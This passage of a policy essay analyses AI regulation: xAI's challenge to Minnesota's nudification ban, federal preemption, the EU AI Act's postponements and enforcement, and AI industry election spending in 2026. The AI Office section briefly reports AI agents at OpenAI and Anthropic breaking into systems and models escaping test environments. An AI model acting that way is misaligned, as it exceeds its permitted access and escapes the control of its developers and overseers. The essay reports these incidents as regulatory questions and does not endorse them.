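xAI sued Keith Ellison, the state attorney general, on July 27, 2026, five days before the law took effect. It argued that the ban restricts speech because of its content and covers far too much. Its lawyers said the law needed exceptions for consent, artistic expression and parody, and complained that Minnesota would punish xAI "for allowing a user to nudify themselves", as Gizmodo's *DOJ Throws Support Behind xAI’s Fight Against Minnesota AI Nudification Ban* reported. xAI says that its own policies already forbid sexualised images of real people without their consent. It has also begun suing users who it says evaded Grok's filters.

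The state replied that any free speech right here belongs to xAI's users, not the company. It also relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that makes it difficult to strike down a whole law before anyone has enforced it. A challenger must show that the law's unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. Minnesota argued that xAI had effectively admitted the ban has many constitutional uses.

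The missing exception for consent looks like a real weakness, since an adult may lawfully make a nude picture of herself. Legislators could fix it with one sentence. Strict liability is a bigger issue. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court held that a city could not punish a bookseller for an obscene book without proof that he knew its contents, because otherwise booksellers would sell only what they had inspected. xAI could make the same argument about a tool that makes millions of pictures. Minnesota could answer that Grok creates the image, whereas the bookseller only stocked the book.

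Kosseff (2026), in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*, expects the appeal to help settle what state of mind an AI company must have before a state can hold it liable. If the courts require proof of knowledge, Minnesota will face a problem like the one Australian prosecutors face in the Medicare case. Recklessness would be easier to prove against a company that kept offering a tool after reports of millions of sexualised images.

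#### What the Justice Department argued

On August 18, the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give its views without becoming a party. The department argued that federal law already addresses many of the same harms more narrowly. It cited the PROTECT Act, which deals with child sexual abuse material, and the Take It Down Act, which gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove intimate images published without consent. It also warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow the AI industry, but did not ask the judge to grant the injunction.

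The two federal laws are not a full substitute. The Take It Down Act helps only after a victim has found the image online and reported it, and by then others may have copied it. Minnesota wanted to stop companies from making the image at all. A state law is not invalid merely because it goes further than a federal one. The department would need to show that the two conflict or that Congress intended the federal rule to be the limit.

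#### The judge ruled on delay, not free speech

On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the ban. Courts in his region weigh four factors when deciding whether to suspend a law: the challenger's chance of winning, the threat of irreparable harm, the balance of harm between the parties, and the public interest. A challenger that fails to show irreparable harm cannot get a suspension, however strong its constitutional argument is.

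Frank found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm, mainly because it had waited 81 days after the governor signed the law. He wrote that a company with a genuine fear of such harm "would have acted more quickly". Minnesota had contrasted xAI with the challengers of the state's new ban on prediction markets, who had filed three suits by early June and had a ruling before August 1. xAI had also moved faster in Colorado, where it sued 82 days before the state's act was due to take effect.

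Frank did not decide whether the ban violates the First Amendment. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, he did not discuss xAI's likelihood of success. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reported that he called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later. His ruling was a victory for Minnesota, but it gives other states little help in determining whether they can pass similar laws.

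#### The appeals court suspended the ban

xAI appealed the same day. By September 9, Frank had also refused to suspend the law during the appeal (Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*, says he stood by his earlier reasoning). The company then asked the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, and on October 2 it got what it wanted. Minnesota's ban had been in force for 62 days.

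The Eighth Circuit's order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Carmenaty (2026) in *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota’s AI “nudification” ban*. It did not decide the constitutional question. The judges may have thought xAI had a good chance of winning, or that Frank had been too strict about the delay, but nobody outside the court can tell.

The order is surprising given the court's recent decisions. In February 2026, the court let Minnesota keep enforcing a law against political deepfakes because the challenger had waited too long (Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026)), though she had waited 16 months and xAI waited less than three. The scope of the October order is also unclear. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) describes the law as on hold, but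 in its original motion xAI asked for protection only for itself.

The ban changed xAI's behaviour even though no public report mentions a penalty. xAI had told the court that it would suspend features for Minnesota users, and *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Grok had changed in the state before Frank ruled. The injunction allows xAI to restore those features.

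A final decision against the ban would make it harder for victims to get a remedy, but they could still sue under general law. Five children have brought a class action against xAI in California, and two Arkansas families have sued over images of their daughters. General law has no $500,000 penalty and no rule that spares victims from proving fault, and they must pay for lawyers instead of leaving the case to Ellison's office.

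### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption first point to the cost of complying with many different laws. Suppose each additional state law costs a company $400,000 a year in legal advice and paperwork. Twenty such laws would cost $8 million a year, which is less than 2% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million but 80% for a start-up that earns $10 million. The start-up might give up, leaving the large developer with one fewer competitor.

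This argument is stronger against some laws than others. California and New York reserve their heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so those duties would not apply to the start-up. Colorado's new law has no such threshold, and a small software firm selling hiring tools in twenty states with similar laws could face a serious burden. The number of bills is a poor measure of that burden because most never pass.

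State AI laws can also affect people in other states. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so a California rule about training may in practice affect customers in Texas, who cannot vote in California. Two states could also impose contradictory duties that no single model can satisfy. These problems are smaller for rules about what a product lets its users do. xAI's response to the Minnesota ban suggests that a company can switch off an image feature in one state only.

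The federal government also has expertise that the states lack. It employs weapons scientists and intelligence analysts who can judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and some of what they know is classified. The fifty state attorneys general cannot all hire good machine-learning engineers, let alone match that expertise. This gap is a convincing reason to have a federal regulator for catastrophic risks, but it does not justify overriding state law before that regulator exists, and the federal reviews of new frontier models that Trump ordered in June 2026 are voluntary.

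### The case against preemption

The main objection to preemption is that it may block state laws without replacing them, as the 2025 moratorium would have done. If AI use had doubled every year, it would have grown about a thousandfold before states could enforce their laws again. At the same rate, it would grow eightfold during the three years in the Obernolte–Trahan draft. That is still a lot, but the draft would at least impose federal duties in the meantime.

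The draft's expiry date also reduces the risk. If Congress did not pass a renewal, states would get their powers back automatically, so developers would have to persuade Congress to act again instead of just blocking a repeal. But developers would have three years to prepare, and governors might find it hard to revive offices that had stopped enforcing the old laws.

Preemption would also end useful policy experiments by states. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that a state can try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". Colorado, for example, replaced its broad law without disrupting businesses in Ohio. New York adjusted its act to resemble California's, which suggests that states can make their laws more consistent on their own. But the change weakened New York's act, and a developer that persuades one large state to accept mild rules can then ask the others to match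 them.

Developers' influence is another reason for caution about preemption. A company that gets its way in California still has to deal with New York and Illinois, but if only Congress could regulate AI, a single win there would apply nationwide. On the other hand, state legislatures often have small staffs and few reporters covering them, which suits the quiet lobbying that Culpepper described. A national fight over preemption attracts so much attention that the industry lost one by a Senate vote of 99 to 1.

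Congress could also set a minimum standard and let states go further, as it has done for medical privacy. This would protect the public better than a ceiling, but it would give up most of the savings businesses want. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". That is a sensible test, and the moratorium clearly failed it. The Obernolte–Trahan draft comes closer on catastrophic risks, where it would add audits and higher penalties. But it would override California's disclosure rule on training data and stop states from regulating model development in ways its drafters had not thought of.

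### After the November elections

Supporters and opponents of preemption both spent money on the November 2026 elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. Once Democrats take control in January 2027, Republicans will need Democratic votes to put a bare moratorium into a budget bill. Democrats cannot easily impose strict rules either, because Trump can veto a bill and overriding him requires two-thirds of each house. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) hopes that the threat of a veto will produce "light-touch" regulation.

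The obvious compromise is preemption in exchange for federal safety duties. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, relayed a report that Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar and Republican Senators Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a safety bill before the election, partly because a researcher had resigned from Anthropic over fears that AI was getting out of control. OpenAI was asking for mandatory national rules at about the same time. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found members of Congress more willing to regulate but warned that the process might be slow.

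Each side also has a reason to wait. Republicans may prefer to see whether courts strike down more state laws, since each ruling would reduce what they would need to offer in return for preemption. Democrats may expect a more favourable president in 2029. Meanwhile, the states' rules continue to apply unless a court suspends them. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, two days before the new Congress begins.

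## The European Union's delayed AI rules and withdrawn liability directive

The European Union's AI Act applies in all 27 member states, and supporters of preemption want a similar single law for the United States. It covers frontier models, hiring tools and deepfakes, and it carries large fines. The Act should be able to close the accountability gap if any comprehensive statute can, but in early December 2026 its main rules for high-risk systems were still a year away, and the Commission had withdrawn a directive that would have made it easier for victims to sue.

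### General-purpose models forced a rewrite

The Commission's April 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their use. It would have banned a few uses, put heavy duties on high-risk ones such as ranking job applicants, and left most others alone. ChatGPT can rank job applicants but can also write a poem, so it had no obvious place in this scheme. The Council and Parliament therefore added a chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026.

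Developers lobbied over revisions to the draft AI Act. In 2022 OpenAI sent EU officials a paper arguing that its general-purpose systems were not high-risk in themselves, as Time magazine revealed the next year. According to Verfassungsblog, the industry campaigned to keep foundation models, the large models on which other products run, out of the Act. In November 2023 France and Germany, which each had a promising start-up to protect, proposed with Italy that such models be left to codes of conduct.

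The developers got only part of what they wanted. Most providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as cyberattacks or a loss of human control. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

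The Act became law on August 1, 2024, with duties that start in stages:

| Duties | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025, with fines a year later | Unchanged |
| Telling users that they are dealing with AI, and labelling deepfakes | August 2, 2026 | Mostly unchanged, but existing generators got until December 2, 2026 to add machine-readable marks |
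| Ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, exams and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

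The new dates come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed on November 19, 2025. The Commission first wanted to link the high-risk duties to the availability of technical standards. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, explains that a transition period would have begun once the standards were ready, and that duties for uses such as credit scoring would have started by December 2, 2027 at the latest. According to the law firm A&O Shearman (2026), legislators preferred fixed dates and chose the latest dates the Commission had proposed. This gave companies certainty, but the duties could no longer start sooner if the standards were ready early.

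The Omnibus went through the EU's ordinary legislative procedure. Parliament and the Council reached a deal in May 2026. Parliament approved it on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026), and the Council followed on June 29. It took effect on July 27, six days before the first high-risk duties would have started. Postponing part of the AI Act took just over eight months, compared with more than three years to pass the Act, though changing a date is much easier than writing a statute.

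The EU has delayed its rules for hiring tools by 16 months and those for regulated products by 12. The rules for hiring tools will apply more than six and a half years after the Commission first proposed them.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the European Union's Omnibus, generally keeps a high-risk system exempt if it reaches the market before the new date, until its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later copies of the same model. A firm could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and still be selling it to new employers in 2030 without meeting the high-risk duties. The Act already had a similar rule, but the postponement lets more systems qualify. Software firms update their products constantly, so how long the exemption lasts will depend heavily on which changes regulators consider significant.

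Legislators loosened other duties as well. Companies once had to ensure that their staff understood AI, but now they only have to support that understanding through measures such as training. Machinery moved to separate safety rules. Other parts of the Omnibus are stricter than the original Act, most clearly the new ban on "nudification". It covers systems built to make intimate images without consent, as well as systems that foreseeably make them and lack reasonable safeguards. Unlike Minnesota's law, the ban has an exception for consent, and a company with reasonable safeguards is not liable for every image that gets past them.

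Culpepper's theory of business power predicts this combination quite well. Nudification had become a scandal, and legislators added a ban on it that the Commission had not proposed. The rules on data quality in hiring software, which few voters were paying attention to, were delayed by 16 months.

### Why the standards were late

The main official reason for the delay was that companies lacked the tools to comply, including harmonised standards. Such a standard might tell a software firm how to test a hiring tool for accuracy, and a firm that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the Act. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023, but they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament briefing.

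Many member states had also been slow to set up the authorities and inspection arrangements that the Act requires. A small Portuguese firm could therefore have been required to use suitable training data while having no standard to follow and possibly no national authority to ask.

This is a good reason for some delay, but delay was avoidable. Standards are voluntary, so a company can comply with the Act without them. The Commission could have published its own specifications sooner, or asked authorities to be lenient with firms that had made an honest attempt to comply. The standards bodies also depend heavily on industry. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in early 2025 that more than half of the 143 members of the main AI standards committee worked for companies or consultancies. Nobody has shown that these members stalled on purpose,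 and some of their employers badly wanted the standards finished.

### Who asked for the delay

Technology companies have plenty of access to EU officials. Corporate Europe Observatory found that 84 of the 97 meetings senior Commission officials held about AI in 2023 were with companies or trade associations. In October 2025, it and the German group LobbyControl used the EU's lobbying register to estimate that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year on EU lobbying, about a third more than two years earlier. The spending figures cover all digital policy and don't show whether the lobbying succeeded.

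The most direct request for a delay came in July 2025, when more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause in the EU's AI rules. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause, but the Commission proposed one four and a half months later.

In between, the standards bodies missed their second deadline, and Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report had urged the EU to cut regulation, called for a pause on high-risk rules. President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American companies. The Financial Times reported in November that the Commission had been discussing changes to the Act with Trump's administration. The Commission said it was acting for the sake of European competitiveness. Because so many Europeans were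 asking for the same thing, it is hard to tell how much difference the American pressure made.

Some critics said the changes went too far, and others said they did not go far enough. A coalition of 127 civil society groups described the wider Omnibus package, which also covers data protection, as the largest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes were "more cosmetic than real", because the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are still excessive and the EU has only given itself more time.

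### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The AI Act lets regulators punish a company, but it does not compensate anyone. The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people who must prove fault when they sue under national law. They must show that someone was careless, that the carelessness affected the AI system's output, and that the output harmed them. The second step is the hardest to prove because the evidence is inside the model.

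The directive would have let a court presume that the defendant's breach of a legal duty caused the AI system's output. The claimant would first have to show that the defendant had broken a duty meant to prevent that kind of harm, that the breach had probably influenced the output, and that the output had caused the damage. The defendant could then try to disprove the link between the breach and the output. If the system was not high-risk, the presumption would apply only where the court thought this link excessively difficult to prove.

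For high-risk systems, a court could also order the provider or user to disclose evidence. The claimant would need a plausible case and would first have to make reasonable efforts to get the evidence. If the company refused, the court could presume that it had broken its duty.

If the rejected job applicant from the Colorado example lived in Lisbon, she could have used the directive to obtain the hiring tool's test records and cite a missing bias check in a claim against its maker. She still has some help from EU equality law, which makes an employer disprove discrimination once a claimant shows facts that suggest it. But that rule is aimed at employers and would probably not help her against the software firm. The directive would have helped the small hotel less, because an agent that collects prices is not a high-risk system, so the hotel could not have used the disclosure rule.

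The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Vice President JD Vance attacked excessive AI regulation at a summit in Paris on the same day, and some critics saw a connection. Axel Voss, the German conservative steering the bill through Parliament, said the withdrawal would benefit only big technology companies.

The timing is weak evidence of American influence, because the proposal had made little progress in more than two years, several governments doubted it was needed, and industry groups had opposed it throughout. Still, missing technical standards cannot explain the withdrawal. The Commission gave up on a rule that would have cost companies money in court and has not replaced it.

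### One claim under the revised Product Liability Directive

The EU did adopt another liability law, the revised Product Liability Directive, in 2024. It covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product even when the customer only uses it online, so OpenAI could not defeat a claim by calling ChatGPT a service. It also covers psychological harm that a doctor would recognise as an injury. American courts treat such harm with more caution.

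Suppose a freelance translator in Lisbon subscribes to an AI agent that runs her home. A faulty update makes the agent turn on her hob at night, starting a fire that burns her hand and damages her kitchen. The update also deletes her family photographs and the files she was translating for a client.

| Loss | Amount | Can she recover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment for her hand | €4,000 | Yes |
| Income lost while it heals | €3,000 | Yes, because the loss follows from her injury |
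| Kitchen repairs | €12,000 | Yes |
| Restoring the photographs | €600 | Yes |
| Redoing the client's files | €5,000 | No, because she used the data for work |

She could recover €19,600 of her €24,600 without proving that anyone was careless, but she would have to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused her losses. A court could order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refused, the court would presume a defect. The court could also presume a defect or causation if the technology made proof excessively difficult and she had shown that her account was likely. If the company is outside the EU, she could sue its importer or its representative in the EU instead.

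The directive leaves out much of what the withdrawn one would have covered. The hotel could not claim under the directive, because only natural persons can and its bookings were business data. The job applicant could not claim either, since unfair rejection is not one of the listed types of damage. Both would have to rely on other national or EU law and its rules of proof.

### The AI Office's first four months of enforcement

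The Omnibus did not change the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, which took effect on schedule on August 2, 2026. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the AI Office has three escalating powers: it can demand documents, then evaluate a model itself, and then require changes, which can include taking the model off the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). For a developer with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with A$198,000 under Australia's basic hacking offence.

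The Office used the first power quickly. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, reports that the Office sent formal requests for information to model providers on August 24. The requests went to more than 30 companies, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers in the EU, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative and thinks it now expects companies to have their paperwork ready.

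In November the Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about their agents' break-ins, including how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). By early December the Commission had apparently not fined any provider of a general-purpose model.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the EU's AI Act covers models that escape from a test environment. The Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, and it largely exempts research and testing before release. An internal agent that no customer can use may therefore fall outside the Act, even if it breaks into a server in Paris. The Commission has a reasonable argument that such an agent is covered, because the Act requires developers to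 reduce risks from the development of their most capable models as well as from their use. But this argument is strongest for a model that the developer later releases, and no court has ruled on it.

Staffing also limits enforcement. The unit responsible for these powers has 36 people, roughly one for each company that received a request (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In the Omnibus, legislators told the Commission to give the Office adequate staff, but they also made the Office responsible for supervising most AI systems that run on their developer's own model, such as ChatGPT, and AI inside the largest online platforms.

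In an open letter that Uuk also describes, three advocacy groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. Without that capacity, the Office could come to depend on the companies for evidence, much as Australian officials relied on OpenAI's account of the Medicare breach.

The Commission is at least trying to stop companies from escaping fines just by dragging out an investigation for five years. Under its draft rules, each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year limit on fines, up to a maximum of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

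### Whether the postponement was capture or repair

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) found in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* that "red tape" was one of the most common arguments in news coverage of capture, and it was prominent in the case for the Omnibus. This case easily meets some of Carpenter and Moss's conditions for capture. Companies asked for a pause and lobbied hard, and policy moved toward their request. The Commission also changed its position within months of denying that it would.

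The choice of which rules to postpone supports the other explanation. The rules on general-purpose models matter most to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the EU did not postpone them. Companies already had a code of practice to help them comply with those rules, but the standards for high-risk systems did not exist. If frontier developers had controlled the timetable, they would surely have postponed their own duties first. Many of the companies that gained from the delay were banks, manufacturers and employers. The same was true in Colorado, where elected officials also asked for more time.

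The postponement therefore looks mostly like a repair, needed partly because EU institutions had missed their own deadlines. Lobbying may well have lengthened the delay and probably helped loosen the duties that changed alongside it. The withdrawal of the liability directive is harder to defend as a repair, though governments did not want the bill and it could have failed without pressure from the US government or American tech companies.

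The standards bodies' progress in 2027 will be a better test of the Commission's reason for the delay. If they finish in time and the Commission still asks for another postponement, it can no longer cite unfinished standards.

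## Industry money in the 2026 US elections and studies of regulatory capture

The EU's lobbying register records what technology companies spend but not what they get for it. Spending and results are somewhat easier to compare in American elections, because political committees must report how much they spend on each federal candidate and the results are public. In the 2026 midterms, people and companies in the AI industry spent heavily on both sides of the argument over regulation. The side that wanted lighter rules got the result it wanted in a New York primary in June, but in November it lost the contest it had spent the most on.

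### Two networks with opposite aims

Most of this money passed through super PACs, which are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Super PACs must disclose their donors, but allied nonprofits often do not have to.

Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state AI laws, an idea the Senate had rejected in July 2025. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together promised $50 million. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reports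 that the network also campaigns against candidates who want to halt data centre construction.

Public First, a network that wants stronger safeguards, began a few months later to oppose it. Brad Carson, who called the Obernolte–Trahan draft a "generational mistake", leads the network. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, and said that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines", as WYSU (2026), a public radio station, reported. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis for The Intercept (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the gift on elections. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million himself. The restriction on the company's gift is also less effective if the gift pays for policy work that other donors would otherwise have funded, because those donors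 could then spend their money on elections.

Each network has one arm for each party. Leading the Future's Democratic arm is Think Big, and its Republican arm is American Mission. This lets the same donors fund ads that promise some voters a fight against President Trump and ads that promise others a loyal Republican. Fortune (2026) reported that advertising from AI and cryptocurrency groups in the March Illinois primaries focused on opposing Trump's administration and only occasionally alluded to the groups' industries.

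The AI industry's spending on the 2026 elections follows a model set by the cryptocurrency industry. Crypto's main super PAC, Fairshake, raised a very large fund before the 2024 elections. It spent part of the fund opposing politicians who favoured strict rules and smaller amounts supporting friendly candidates in both parties. Candidates could then guess what might happen if they became the next target.

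The Intercept found that the Leading the Future network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). When a committee pays such a company, the committee's public filing may show only the company's name, so voters cannot tell who eventually received the money or what it bought. A watchdog group alleges that the practice breaks federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not answer The Intercept's questions about it.

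### Why the published totals differ

News reports' totals for AI election spending range from tens of millions of dollars to half a billion. Most of these totals can be right because they count different things. White warns in *Tech Influence Watch*, a tracker of technology money in politics, that the same dollar can appear as a donation, as money a committee has raised and later as spending on a race, so adding these figures counts it more than once. Many totals also include spending by the cryptocurrency industry, which spent about twice as much as the AI industry.

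The narrower figures come from several sources. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported Leading the Future's April statement of how much it and its affiliates had raised. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) added up gifts from AI companies, executives and investors. White's *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026) used federal filings to count spending on particular candidates.

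| Amount | Date | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $526.6 million | Running total | Contributions from AI and cryptocurrency donors | White |
| $250 million | November 3 | Spending on federal races by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs | White |
| Over $180 million | September 29 | Gifts from AI donors to super PACs and nonprofits | Campaign Legal Center |
| Over $140 million | April | Money Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised | Axios |
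| $79 million | November 3 | Spending by all AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats | White |
| $50.7 million | October 29 | Spending by the two main networks in primaries | Sledge |
| About $10 million | November 5 | Spending by Leading the Future in the general election | Stan |

The $79 million figure is the best one for examining who won which race, but it is much smaller than the amount raised. Leading the Future announced a total of $140 million and ended the campaign with just over $20 million left. Even if it had been responsible for the entire $79 million, which it was not, more than $40 million would be unaccounted for. Staff, general advertising about AI and state politics could explain much of the gap. The announced total may also include pledges, and Brockman later decided not to give the second half of his.

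In White's figures, AI groups spent $50.2 million helping Democrats and $28.8 million helping Republicans. Nearly all of the gap comes from the $21.3 million that the two networks spent on a single New York primary. Money spent against one Democrat in a primary apparently counts as help for the others, so the gap may not mean that AI groups favoured Democrats.

### How Alex Bores lost in New York

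Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member and co-author of the RAISE Act, ran for New York's open 12th District seat in Congress. Leading the Future chose him as its first target in November 2025. According to Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Bores was then far from the front of a crowded Democratic field, and the attack helped his campaign by making him better known.

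According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. The total is slightly more than Sledge's figure of $21.3 million. White's figures imply about $27 million, presumably because they include smaller AI groups and cryptocurrency money. By any of these counts, at least a quarter of AI super PAC spending on congressional races in the 2026 elections went to this race.

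On June 23, Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another Democrat. Leading the Future kept a prominent supporter of AI regulation out of Congress while spending about half as much as its opponents. But it did not gain an obvious ally, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety.

This result does not show whether the advertising worked. Bores might have finished fifth if Leading the Future had ignored him, or first if it had spent the same money without drawing attention to itself. Public First's $15 million may have had little effect, or may have been the reason he came second. Many voters probably had other reasons to prefer Lasher. Bores himself thought the money had drawn more attention to AI, as he told The Intercept.

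According to an article reposted by the advocacy group Encode, Carson called the result "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because it had shown how much money supporters of AI safety could raise. He also claimed that pressure from his network had led OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future. Carson had reason to present the defeat favorably, but OpenAI's leaders did move away from Leading the Future over the following months.

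### The South Carolina Senate race

Leading the Future spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other competitive general election in November. It supported the Republican, Darline Graham, who lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews. Andrews had called her "Data Center Darline" during the campaign.

Stan puts the spending by two linked super PACs at $4.8 million. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, gives nearly $4.1 million for Graham's primary runoff and the general election combined. The difference may come from late filings or from how each writer treated Building the Future, a new super PAC that supports data centres. It had spent $400,000 on Graham by mid-October, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

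The nickname suggests that Andrews saw Graham's association with data centres as a weakness, but it does not show that AI money caused Graham's defeat. On the same night, Democrats won Senate seats in Iowa, Kansas and Texas, where AI groups had spent little or nothing. A Republican with no connection to the industry might well have lost in South Carolina too.

### A poor November for both sides' Republicans

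By one count earlier in the year, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, one had lost, and two were still waiting for a vote. Public First Action had supported candidates in 11 races, and all but Bores had won. These figures come from a press article on the website of Democratic Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

A political committee's win rate is weak evidence of its influence if it backs candidates who were going to win anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calls this the "back the winners" strategy. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Safe contests made up 61% of the races that AI and cryptocurrency groups entered, but only 18% of their spending. A group might spend money on safe races to reward a future committee chair, or to advertise a 90% success rate to everyone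 else.

AI and cryptocurrency groups had backed the losing side in nine of the 12 competitive races that had results by the morning after the election. They had spent $74.7 million on the losers and $28.3 million on the winners. Most of the losing money came from cryptocurrency groups, and $64 million of the total went into one Senate race in Ohio. By White's race-by-race figures, AI groups spent about $7 million on the losing side, and not all of it came from opponents of regulation. Public First's network, for instance, had spent $960,000 on the primary campaign of Rhett Marques, an Alabama Republican who lost in November.

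Supporters of regulation had some clearer successes. In Colorado's 8th District, Democrat Manny Rutinel beat the incumbent, Gabe Evans, after Public First spent $600,000 against Evans. In North Carolina, Leading the Future helped Republican Laurie Buckhout win her primary. The Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group that wants stronger AI rules, then spent $612,000 against her, and she lost.

Stan cites a Fortune tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans supported by either side of the AI industry lost. If voters had mainly been choosing between strict and light regulation, Public First's Republicans should have done better than Leading the Future's. A swing toward Democrats explains the pattern more easily.

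#### The donors' own verdicts

OpenAI's leaders had given up on the strategy before the November elections. Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give another $25 million and called the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). A few days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, which Charles (2026) treated as an admission of failure in *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively*. Leading the Future reported no new donations between July and September.

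Many of the candidates Leading the Future supported ran in safe seats and will now be in Congress, so Public First overstated the November results when it called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". How those candidates vote on preemption will be a better measure of the value of the group's money than its win rate.

### What election results cannot show

A donor may care more about the politicians who watch a campaign than about the candidate it targets. Suppose 40 members of Congress are thinking of sponsoring a strict AI bill. A super PAC spends $8 million against one candidate, which frightens ten of the 40 into working on something else. The filings would show only the $8 million spent in that one race, just as they would if the campaign had frightened nobody.

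A super PAC's election record can understate how well it deters politicians, because it has no need to attack anyone who has already backed down. The politicians it does attack are the ones it failed to scare, and they may be unusually confident or popular.

Even a small effect on elections could be worth a lot to the industry. Bores told NOTUS, a news site, that $100 million was "just a [venture capital] investment" for people whose returns could be trillions. If a friendlier Congress were worth $10 billion to the industry, a donor group that spent $100 million would break even by making one a single percentage point more likely, a change too small to detect by counting wins and losses.

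There is little direct evidence that AI money deterred legislators. An article from around January 2026, reposted by the blog The Greek Courier (2026), said that operatives in both parties privately regarded Leading the Future as a force that every campaign in a competitive primary had to account for. The operatives were anonymous, and a campaign can account for a threat by raising more money instead of changing its candidate's position. White also says that much of Fairshake's power in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of it, but that claim concerns a different industry with a longer record.

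New York is a more suggestive case. Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on a weaker RAISE Act in December 2025, the month after Leading the Future announced its campaign against Bores. But direct lobbying and the wish to match California's law could explain her decision even if the campaign had no effect.
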